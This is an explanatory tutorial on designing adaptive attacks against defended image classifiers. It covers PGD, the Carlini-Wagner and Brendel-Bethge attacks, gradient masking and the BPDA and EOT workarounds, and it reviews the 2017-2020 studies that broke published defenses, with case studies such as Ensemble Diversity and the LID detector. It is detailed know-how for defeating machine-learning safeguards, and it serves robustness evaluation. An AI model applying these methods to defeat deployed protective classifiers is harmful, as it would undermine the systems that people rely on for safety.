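# How to design an attack for a specific defense against adversarial examples

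## What an attacker of a defended classifier is trying to do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In 2013, two groups independently worked out how to produce such inputs for neural networks, and researchers have been proposing defenses ever since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the number of defended models in the hundreds over the past decade. Few of the defenses have lasted. A new one typically withstands the standard attacks but fails once somebody studies how it works and designs an attack for it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

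Most of the work concerns image classifiers, partly because pixel values are almost continuous, so gradient-based methods apply to them directly, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes. A classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. These scores are called logits and written z(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

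### The budget and the score

For an image x with correct label y, an adversarial example is a second image x′ that lies within a distance ε of x and that the classifier does not label y. A targeted attack is harder because the attacker chooses a wrong class t in advance and succeeds only if the classifier labels x′ as t.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. A common setting is 8/255 in L∞, which allows every colour value of every pixel to change simultaneously, each by up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Attacks on undefended networks can succeed with much smaller changes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a large image classifier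 fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

A small perturbation limit is meant to keep the correct label the same. Real attackers have no reason to stay within it, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such limits match real threats poorly. They still use them because they make claims precise and because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

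Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right when an attacker perturbs each one within the budget. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right without an attacker. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Bunzel tabulates 98 models trained to resist attack at a budget of 8/255. On average they reach 87.49 percent clean and 53.44 percent robust accuracy. The most robust model reaches 93.6 percent clean and 75.28 percent robust accuracy. If someone reports 85 percent robust accuracy for a new defense at this budget, which is higher than any model in the table, it is more likely that their attack was weak than that the defense is that robust.

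A weak attack can produce such a number because an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The true figure depends on the worst perturbation the budget allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 permitted levels at 8/255, so evaluators cannot try every combination and instead search for a perturbation that causes a misclassification. If they find none, either none exists or the search was poor, and they cannot tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

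A defense therefore has to come with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. The usual assumption is the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the network's architecture, its weights and the defense itself. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that security should not depend on keeping the algorithm secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds that if the defense makes random choices when it classifies an image, the attacker knows the distribution of those choices but not their outcomes.

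Carlini and colleagues allow this exception only for a secret that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract by querying the system. Fresh noise for every image qualifies, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by comparing the observed output with the expected one. The attacker must also stay within the limits of the claim being tested. If a defense is claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example at distance 2 does not refute that claim.

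### Projected gradient descent

Random noise is a bad way to look for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion draws, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure. Gradients work much better because they indicate which way to change every pixel at once.

The attacker first needs a loss L(x, y) that grows as the classifier does worse on the image x. The default is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class y. An attack keeps the classifier's weights fixed and changes the image to raise this loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it.

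Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does this in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the standard test. For an L∞ budget the update is

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_n + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_n, y))\big)$$

Here xₙ is the image after n steps, and x₀ is a random point within the budget. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry per pixel value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function replaces each entry with its sign (+1, −1, or 0 if the entry is zero), and α is the step size. The projection, Proj, moves any pixel value more than ε from its value in the original image back to the edge of the permitted range, and also keeps it between 0 and 1. With an L2 budget, the step uses the gradient scaled to unit length instead of its sign. The procedure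 raises the loss, so it is "descent" only in the sense that it lowers the negative loss.

A two-pixel image is enough to illustrate a step. Let x = (0.50, 0.40) belong to class A. Let the logit for A be 6 times the second pixel, and the logit for B be 4 times the first pixel plus 0.2. At x the logits are 2.40 for A and 2.20 for B, so the classifier correctly predicts A. Set ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02, and suppose the random start is (0.52, 0.40), where A still leads by 0.12.

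The gradient of the cross-entropy there is about (1.9, −2.8), so raising the first pixel or lowering the second increases the loss. The signs are (+1, −1), and the step leads to (0.54, 0.38). The first pixel is now 0.04 from its original value, more than the budget allows, so the projection sets it to 0.53. At (0.53, 0.38) the scores are 2.28 for A and 2.32 for B, so the classifier outputs B and the attacker has an adversarial example. One more step would reach (0.53, 0.37), the worst point in the budget, where B leads by 0.10.

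Real attacks take more steps. A typical recent defense paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), reports results for PGD with 20 and with 100 steps of size ε/10. Twenty such steps can move a pixel by a total of 2ε, just enough to cross its permitted range once.

PGD can stop at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and networks trained on adversarial examples, so it does not carry over to a defense that interferes with the gradient.

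### The Carlini-Wagner attack and the margin loss

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss inside it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the classifier answer t:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \qquad \text{subject to}\quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first term is the size of the perturbation in the chosen norm. The second is a loss f that falls to zero or below once the attack has succeeded, and the constant c sets its weight relative to the first. If c is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimizes the objective, and if c is too large, the attack succeeds with a larger perturbation than it needs. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that works. On the two-pixel classifier, a perfect search in L∞ would find a perturbation of just over 0.02. An evaluator can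 then compute robust accuracy as the fraction of images for which the smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε.

The loss itself has outlived many of the details around it:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z(x')_i - z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, so it is negative when the target wins. The confidence parameter κ sets how large a lead the target must reach before the attack stops. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as the target's logit equals the highest of the others, which gives adversarial examples right at the boundary between classes. With κ = 0.05, the attack would continue past the point (0.53, 0.38) from the example above, because B leads there by only 0.04.

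A loss built on such a gap between logits is called a margin loss. PGD can also use one, with the sign flipped because PGD maximizes its loss. For an untargeted attack, this loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct class's logit, and a positive value means the classifier has misclassified the input.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for the loss f, and the quality of the adversarial examples differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, which earlier papers had mostly recommended, did worst. It uses probabilities, whose gradients can be about a million times smaller near the original image than near the adversarial example, so no single c suits the whole search. Logits change far more evenly between the two images.

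### How an attack can fail while adversarial examples remain

Suppose a defender multiplies both logits of the two-pixel classifier by 1,000. The classifier's answers don't change, and (0.53, 0.38) is still an adversarial example. But at the start of the attack, A's logit now exceeds B's by 120 instead of 0.12, and in 32-bit arithmetic softmax rounds the probability of B to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then also zero, so PGD doesn't move. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would conclude that the classifier is robust. The margin loss is computed on the logits, so its gradient still gives PGD a direction that reduces A's lead.

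Something similar happened with defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. Its proposers reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to unusually large inputs to the softmax. They scaled those inputs down, made two other small changes to a standard attack, and made the network output the class they chose for 96.4 percent of handwritten digits.

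The general name for this is gradient masking, which means that a model's gradients are useless for finding the adversarial examples that exist. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier. This classifier has no gradient to follow, but adversarial examples made for a smoothed version of it often fool it. Athalye and colleagues distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that change with the defense's random draws, and gradients that vanish or explode over a very long computation. In each case, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues, the defense exploits a weakness of certain attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

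How PGD fails depends on where the defense intervenes. Preprocessing defenses, including "purification" methods that try to remove the perturbation, alter the image before the classifier receives it. If that step rounds values, or discards pixels and reconstructs them, no usable gradient passes back through it, and a perturbation computed for the bare classifier may not survive the cleaning. (The usual answer is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, BPDA, which puts a differentiable stand-in there when computing gradients.)

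Other defenses change the architecture or the training loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) breaks thirteen defenses, one of which keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps, and the gradient at one point doesn't predict the loss a short distance away. Changing the training loss can have the same effect as multiplying the logits by 1,000.

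Randomized defenses add noise or blend the image with others picked at random. Each gradient is then computed for a single random draw, and the next draw may undo the attacker's step unless the attacker averages over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Ensembles combine several networks, and the way they are combined may cause the attacker's problem. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' cases, the defense passed the outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm. This was so numerically unstable that it ruined the gradients.

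Detectors, which reject inputs they judge adversarial, can defeat PGD even when every gradient is sound. PGD tries to make the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong class, and some detectors reject inputs with unusually high confidence. An adversarial example with ordinary confidence would get through, but PGD's loss doesn't favor one. The loss is therefore not consistent, meaning that a higher value does not always indicate a stronger attack on the full defense.

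Adversarial training is the main exception to this record. It runs an attack during training and teaches the network the correct labels for the results. Mądry and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is the attack, approximated with PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack finds. The method costs computing time and clean accuracy, and even the best model in Bunzel's table loses about 18 points under attack. Still, what it gains is real robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, go so far as to say that every other defense resting on experiments alone has ended up broken.

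One defense combined random noise with an ensemble of a network's inner layers. It kept 62 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks that many researchers treat as the standard benchmark. An attack designed for this defense reduced its accuracy to 11 percent with the same limit on perturbation size.

An attacker needs only one method that works, so the defender has to rule out all of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask people who have finished building a defense to try as hard as they can to break it. When a standard attack fails, that shows only that this particular attack doesn't work. An adaptive attack tests the broader claim that no input within the budget can defeat this exact defense.

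## How the tactics were learned from broken defenses, 2017 to 2020

Much of what evaluators know about designing adaptive attacks comes from four papers that appeared between 2017 and 2020. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four. Three report attacks on other researchers' defenses, and one gives guidelines for testing defenses. The later papers deal partly with mistakes people made when applying the earlier ones.

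### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked all ten methods from the first seven papers to propose detectors. Some methods trained a second network to tell adversarial images from natural ones. Others ran statistical tests on the pixels or on the network's inner layers, or checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same when the image was blurred or the network was randomly changed.

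Carlini and Wagner began with an attacker who doesn't know about the detector and runs a strong standard attack on the classifier alone. Six of the ten detection methods did much worse against this attacker than their proposers had believed. They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and measured how much larger the average perturbation had to be than on an undefended network. Five methods made no difference, three made a slight difference, and two helped only on simple datasets. The most effective method, which switches off parts of the network at random, made the necessary perturbations on CIFAR-10 about five times larger. These perturbations were still too small to see, but Carlini and Wagner called this the only defense they had not completely broken.

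The hard part was choosing a loss that would make the same image fool both the classifier and the detector. The obvious choice often made a defense look much stronger than it was. When Carlini and Wagner reused a loss that had beaten two other detectors, the random switching-off method still caught 60 percent of their adversarial examples. With a loss written for that method, their attack succeeded 98 percent of the time.

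They advised defenders to use a strong iterative attack, show that an attacker who knows the defense still fails, report false alarms along with detections, test on more than handwritten digits, and release the code. One detector worked on digits only because the border pixels of those images are almost always zero and standard attacks change them. Most of the papers they studied had followed none of this advice.

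### Nine conference papers in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined all the defenses from one year of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They excluded two that came with mathematical proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without access to the model, which left nine. Seven of these relied on what they named obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that a defense's design necessarily causes. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two defenses were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claims.

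In 2017, attackers mostly had to find the right loss for each detector. In 2018, they also began to diagnose why a defense's gradient was useless and apply the fix for that cause, a method that carries over from one defense to another.

For what Athalye and colleagues call shattered gradients, the missing or wrong ones, the repair is BPDA, which they introduced in this paper. For stochastic gradients, which change with the defense's random draws, they used EOT, from earlier work by Athalye and others. Vanishing or exploding gradients usually come from a defense that runs a long loop and feeds each result into the next step. For those they proposed reparameterization. Suppose that a defense g pulls every image toward the set of images that some generative model can produce. The attacker chooses a differentiable function h whose outputs the defense leaves alone, so that

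$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for all } z,$$

and then searches over z instead of over pixels. The gradient now runs only through h and the classifier, and the loop drops out of the calculation.

In practice, the repairs did not always match the causes. Two of the seven defenses ran long loops, and BPDA broke one of them. Against the other, reparameterization produced adversarial examples that would have defeated a perfect version of the defense, but the real version was imperfect and altered them. BPDA then succeeded 45 percent of the time, making this the one defense that was only partially broken.

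They also described symptoms that suggest obfuscated gradients before an evaluator knows the cause. For example, if random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none, something is wrong with the gradient attack.

### The guidelines of 2019

By this time there were enough broken evaluations to generalize from. Carlini and colleagues wrote up what had been learned as principles followed by a checklist, and put the document's source online so that others could amend it. Some of the nine authors had built well-known defenses. Mądry had worked on adversarial training, and Nicolas Papernot on defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had broken.

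The checklist has 25 headings in three tiers. The first tier covers flaws that can invalidate a robustness claim, such as a vague threat model or an attack that has access to only part of the defense. The second covers pitfalls that apply to many defenses but not all, such as stopping the attack before it has converged, running several nearly identical attacks, or never trying one that doesn't use gradients. The third covers special cases, including trying a new attack on a defense already known to be broken to make sure the attack works.

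Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, because a real attacker can try them all on each image. Suppose attack A fools the model on half the test images and attack B fools it on the other half. Reporting either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 50 percent, but counting image by image gives zero.

The authors included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations in which it would have revealed the flaw. Even so, they call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and open it by telling readers not to follow it mindlessly. A useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses of the time, including Mądry's adversarial training, failed to satisfy them all.

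In their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner included an attacker unaware of the detector only to show that some detectors failed even then. Other researchers later cited the study to support testing against such an attacker. In the guidelines, Carlini and colleagues find no justification for studying that attacker at all, and they report that Carlini and Wagner regret not making their purpose explicit.

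### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate some idea clearly, and if two defenses shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they took only one. They report every defense they initially selected, so they did not keep only the ones that broke. All thirteen broke, but they were not a random sample, so this result does not estimate the share of published defenses that would break. The 2018 round is better evidence of that share because it covered every eligible paper at one conference, though there were only nine.

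Ten of the thirteen defenses ended with at most about 5 percent accuracy under attack, or were hardly more difficult to attack than an undefended model. The other three kept some robustness, but one of them, which kept 43.9 percent accuracy, was built on an adversarially trained network that reached 42.5 percent by itself. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that the original evaluations had overstated robustness, not to reduce accuracy to zero, and they allow that some versions of these techniques may have merit. The proposers of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

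Unlike in earlier rounds, most of the defenses in this round had already faced adaptive attacks from their own proposers. Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested this way at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They cite the earlier rounds for the first two figures, so the trend is based on a few dozen defenses at most. "Nearly all" is also generous, since they found no explicit adaptive evaluation in four of their own thirteen cases. The increase is still clear enough. All nine of the 2018 defenses were claimed to withstand adaptive attackers, but by this count most of those claims had not been adequately tested.

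Access to the defenses' code improved over the same years. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of their ten detectors, even after asking. Four of the nine defenses in the 2018 round had complete code available, and the attackers spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as evaluating them. By 2020, the code for all thirteen was public or available on request, and Tramèr and colleagues read it for clues about where to attack.

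### Simplicity and the six themes

The overarching theme Tramèr and colleagues draw from the thirteen cases is to keep the attack simple. They start as close as they can to ordinary gradient descent on a suitable loss and add something only when the simpler version fails. They do this because a simple attack can fail for only a few reasons, which the attacker can check, while an attack with four loss terms can fail in many ways at once. They report that their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks the defenses' proposers had tried.

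Under this they list six more specific themes. The number after each is how many of the thirteen defenses they mark as illustrating it.

1. Attack the full defense, or something close to it (7). If the attacker can differentiate the whole defense, the attack should run through all of it, preprocessing included, without extra loss terms unless it needs them.
2. Find the parts that matter and target those (6). A complicated defense often depends on one or two components, and an attack on them alone is easier to optimize.
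3. Change the objective to make the attack simpler (6). The attacker might run a multi-targeted attack, which aims at each wrong class in turn and keeps the best result, or try to match the internal features of a benign image from another class.
4. Make sure that the loss is consistent (5). With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimizer can end up with an image that the defense handles correctly.
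5. Try different ways of optimizing the loss (5). This covers step sizes, numbers of steps and restarts, as well as attacks that use only the model's scores or labels.
6. Use a strong adaptive attack when combining a defense with adversarial training (3). If the attack used in training is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

The sixth theme is advice for defenders more than attackers. In all three cases it is based on, at least one version of the combined defense was less robust than adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues found the same in 2018 with a defense that re-encodes each pixel value as a string of bits.

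Even the most common theme applies to only about half the defenses, which fits Tramèr and colleagues' view that no single strategy would have broken them all. The counts are a rough guide. We can't tell from them how often an evaluator will need each tactic, because the authors avoided near-duplicates. The counts also omit some of what the attacks used. For example, the multi-targeted attack on one ensemble belongs to the third theme, but the authors list that case only under the first and second. They also don't treat the themes as strict rules. They broke another ensemble with a loss they knew was inconsistent, because they tried the easy version first and it worked.

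### Why adaptive testing had not been enough

Most of these defenses fell even though they had already faced adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological rather than technical". In 2018 attackers had to develop new techniques, but by 2020 the tools they needed were already in the literature. Taking more and larger steps was enough to cut one ensemble's accuracy from 48 to 10 percent. Only the attack that removed the last few points was not yet available when the ensemble's proposers published, and they could have cut accuracy to 7 percent without it.

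Researchers proposing a defense often took an attack that had beaten an earlier defense and ran it on their own without asking what needed to change. For example, Athalye and colleagues designed BPDA for steps that a similar differentiable function can approximate. In 2019, the proposers of one detector applied BPDA to two parts of a four-part loss, though it was poorly suited to those parts. Another team used it sensibly on their defense's preprocessing but did not average over the preprocessing's random choices. Both evaluations counted as adaptive, and both overstated the defense's robustness. An attack is adaptive only in relation to a particular defense, so one copied from an earlier paper is in effect another standard attack.

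Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers like the earlier ones were partly to blame, since these typically showed only the attack that finally worked. A reader could copy it but not see how the attackers had arrived at it or what they had tried first. So the 2020 paper describes each case in the order it happened, from the first reading of the defense through the initial guesses to the final attack, including dead ends. In one of these, they replaced a rough gradient approximation with one that looked more precise and got a slightly worse attack. Most cases end with exercises, some about whether a variant of the defense would hold up or whether a different attack would do better.

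They also ask readers not to use the thirteen attacks as templates. They argue that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust, so surviving earlier attacks is only a sanity check. In their view, each new defense needs an attack designed by hand, starting with reading the defense.

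## Reading the defense and running a first attack

An evaluator starts with a defense, a claimed accuracy and an attack that failed to lower it. In each of thirteen cases, Tramèr and colleagues looked for the reason that attack had failed. They read the paper and the code, wrote down possible reasons, tested them, and revised the list after each attempt. Language-model agents that attack defenses now follow a similar sequence. Much of this work comes before anyone designs a new attack, and sometimes no new attack is needed to break the defense.

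### Reproducing the claim

The evaluator first runs the proposers' own attack on their own code and trained model, and checks that the accuracy matches the published figure. This check requires a specific claim, such as Athalye and colleagues' example of 90 percent accuracy within an L∞ distance of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. If the proposers offer several versions of the defense, the evaluator uses the one they report as strongest.

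If the evaluator hasn't first reproduced the claimed accuracy, a low accuracy later on is hard to interpret, because the evaluator's copy of the defense may be faulty. For the defense that re-encodes pixel values as strings of bits, Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the claimed 80 percent using the proposers' attack. Their own attack then reduced accuracy to 30 percent. Because they had changed only the attack, the 50-point drop was due to a flaw in the original evaluation.

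### Writing out what the defense computes

The evaluator then writes the defense as a short algorithm that begins with the image and ends with the output. The attacker faces a model whose weights are already fixed, so the evaluator can skip any theory that only explains how training produced them. One of Tramèr and colleagues' cases came with many proofs about a new training loss, but its test-time computation fits on one line:

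$$f(x) = \arg\min_i \|g(x) - \mu_i\|_2$$

The network g turns the image into a vector, and the defense picks the class i whose fixed target vector μᵢ is nearest to it.

Another case was a classifier based on the theory of variational autoencoders, a kind of generative model. Tramèr and colleagues set the theory aside and wrote down the loop in the code. For each class, an encoder network produces a distribution over hidden vectors. The defense draws ten vectors from it, and two decoder networks reconstruct the image and the label from each one. The defense sums four terms to score each vector, then combines the ten scores into the logit for that class. With this description, an attacker can examine the three networks, the random sampling and the four terms separately.

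The code is a better guide to a defense than the paper because the code is what runs. For example, Mixup Inference is a defense that blends each input with other images picked at random. The paper's main text describes an adaptive attack that averages several finished perturbations, but its appendix describes one that averages gradients during a single attack. Tramèr and colleagues found the first version in the code. It is the weaker attack because averaging perturbations that each failed is unlikely to produce one that works.

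A defense's code can also differ from its description in the paper. One detector counts the gradient descent steps needed to change an input's label. The original code for those steps leaves out the sign function that standard L∞ PGD uses, and the paper doesn't define PGD. Anyone who rebuilt the detector from the paper with a standard attack library would have tested a different defense.

### The success condition and the assumption

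Next, the evaluator writes down exactly when an input counts as a successful attack. For a classifier f with a detector D, there are three requirements:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq y, \qquad D(x') = \text{accept}$$

The details of the success condition depend on the defense. A detector needs a threshold, which defenders usually set to reject a fixed share of clean images, such as 5 percent. A randomized defense can give different answers to the same image, so the condition has to include how often the classifier must be wrong. For two such defenses, Athalye and colleagues also report results under a strict rule that an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong ten times out of ten. If three networks decide by majority vote, two of them must choose the same wrong class. If the defense averages their probabilities instead, one very confident network can sometimes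 outweigh the other two.

For the rest of the evaluation, the evaluator checks every candidate input against this written condition, because a higher loss doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeded.

The attacker also writes down, next to the condition, the assumption that the defense relies on. For example, one detector works only if random noise changes the logits of adversarial examples more than those of clean images. The attacker therefore looks for a misclassified image whose logits are as steady under noise as a clean image's. Tramèr and colleagues call it a common misconception that all adversarial examples share the peculiarities of those produced by standard attacks.

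### Listing hypotheses and testing the cheapest first

The evaluator can now list reasons the original attack may have failed. It may have taken too few steps, lost the gradient in some component, ignored the defense's randomness, or used a loss that doesn't match the success condition. Some of these take minutes to test and others take days, so it makes sense to start with those that need only a changed setting or a line of code.

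Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the nearest-target defense's largest logit was usually near 0 and the others near −200. This reminded them of defensive distillation, so they divided the logits by a constant, which had worked against that defense. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 24 to 18 percent. Rescaling doesn't change the classifier's answers, so the drop showed that the original attack had a problem with its loss. But most of the accuracy remained, so scale was only part of the problem. They then wrote a loss based directly on the nearest-target rule, and accuracy fell below 0.5 percent.

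A simple first attack is sometimes enough to break a defense. One defense takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the networks' probabilities, even though averaging differs from voting. Accuracy fell to 1.5 percent at a perturbation budget of 0.031, whereas the original paper had reported 13.5 percent at a budget three times as large.

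### Ensemble Diversity

An evaluator should get a standard attack working properly before tailoring one to the defense. A tailored attack usually uses the same optimizer, so a bad step size will weaken it too, and the evaluator may then blame the new loss function.

The clearest case is Ensemble Diversity, which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. They trained three networks together and rewarded them for spreading their remaining probability over different wrong classes. A working document for this defense could be very short:

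| Entry | Ensemble Diversity |
|---|---|
| Claim | 48.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, with an L∞ budget of 0.01 |
| Test-time computation | Average the three networks' probabilities and pick the class with the highest average |
| Success condition | Within the budget, a wrong class has a higher average than the correct one |
| Assumption | An adversarial example for one network is less likely to fool the others |
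| Hypothesis | The original attacks stopped too early |

The diversity reward isn't used at test time. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the training objective that would mask gradients, so they expected ordinary attacks to work. The assumption is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because a white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the networks' average output instead of relying on an example made for one network to fool the rest.

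The published results already looked odd. Pang and colleagues had used seven attacks, but three of them were closely related: PGD, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM, which is PGD without the random start), and BIM with momentum. They ran all three for only 10 steps of size ε/10. At a budget of 0.01, PGD left even an undefended ensemble at 23.4 percent accuracy.

Tramèr and colleagues also found it suspicious that the ensemble beat an adversarially trained model by 30.4 to 27.8 percent at a budget of 0.02. But the first figure comes from PGD and the second from BIM. Under BIM alone the ensemble led by 31.0 to 27.8 percent, and under PGD alone it trailed by 30.4 to 32.8 percent. This makes the comparison weaker evidence than they suggest, though it is still strange that the defenses ranked in opposite orders under two nearly identical attacks.

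One problem with the settings is that ten steps of ε/10 move a pixel by at most ε, but its permitted range is 2ε wide. After PGD's random start, a pixel in one half of that range can't reach the opposite edge, even if every step points the same way. BIM starts in the middle and can just reach either edge. That may be why BIM did slightly better than PGD at a budget of 0.01, leaving 46.6 percent accuracy instead of 48.4.

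Tramèr and colleagues first used only PGD. When they tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48 to 26 percent. Increasing the number of steps lowered it further, to 20 percent with 50 steps and 10 percent with 250. More steps made no difference, which suggested that the attack had converged. They then attacked each image three times from different random starts, and accuracy fell to 7 percent.

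### The Brendel-Bethge attack

For the remaining images, they switched to the Brendel-Bethge attack, which Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. While PGD starts near the original image and searches for one that the model misclassifies, the Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an already misclassified image, often far away, and moves closer to the original.

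Let m(x) be the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, so that m is zero on the boundary between right and wrong answers. A binary search between the original image x and the starting image finds a point x̃ on this boundary. Each later step δ then solves a small optimization problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|x - \tilde{x} - \delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(\tilde{x}) + \nabla m(\tilde{x})\cdot\delta = 0, \quad \|\delta\|_2^2 \le r, \quad \tilde{x}+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

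The step brings the image as close to the original as possible. The first constraint keeps the image on the boundary, which the attack treats as locally flat. The second limits the step to a "trust region" of size r, where that approximation should hold, and the third keeps pixel values valid.

The original image for the earlier two-pixel classifier was (0.50, 0.40). Suppose the attack starts at (0.90, 0.20), which the classifier labels B. The binary search reaches the boundary at about (0.529, 0.386), an L∞ distance of 0.029 from the original. The attack then moves along the boundary to (0.52, 0.38), at a distance of 0.02, and no point on the boundary is closer.

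Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are more reliable near the boundary, and that attacks can get stuck when they cross regions far from it. Their attack is also easy to tune. Making r a hundred times too large or too small reduced its performance by less than 15 percent, whereas a tenfold error in the Carlini-Wagner attack's learning rate reduced that attack's performance by almost 50 percent. Repetition still matters, because using one run and one setting instead of five runs and eight settings reduced performance by 15 to 19 percent.

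The attack's advantage over PGD depends on the model. In untargeted L∞ tests, it lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained digit classifier to 49.1 percent, compared with 60.1 for PGD. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the two attacks left accuracy practically equal, at 57.0 and 57.1 percent. The attack also needs a usable gradient at the boundary, so it doesn't solve the problem of a component with no gradient.

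Against Ensemble Diversity, Tramèr and colleagues made the starting images for the Brendel-Bethge attack with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.15, fifteen times the permitted 0.01. The starting images may exceed the budget because only the final image has to satisfy the success condition. Twenty steps of the Brendel-Bethge attack lowered accuracy from 7 to 5 percent, and repeating the attack a few times on the images still classified correctly lowered it to zero.

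### A detector that missed confident examples

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) shows how much can depend on a single setting. It measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated it from an input's distances r₁ to r_k to its k nearest neighbours in a sample of clean images:

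$$\text{estimated LID} = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of about 1.4, while distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19. Ma and colleagues computed this estimate in each layer of the network and trained a simple classifier on the results. They assumed that adversarial examples lie slightly off the surface where natural images are found and therefore have higher estimates.

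"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" studied LID mainly to learn about adversarial examples and didn't present it as a full defense. It ran the attacks at default settings and left attack confidence to future work. It also tried an adaptive attack with an added loss term that penalized high LID, but this attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explain that the gradient of this term depends on the current nearest neighbours, but other images may become the nearest as the input moves.

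Athalye and colleagues left that term out. They attacked the classifier without using any knowledge of the detector and searched for high-confidence examples, in which the wrong class leads by a wide margin. Accuracy fell to 2 percent at an L∞ budget of 0.015, and the detector accepted 97 percent of the adversarial examples, compared with 98 percent of clean images.

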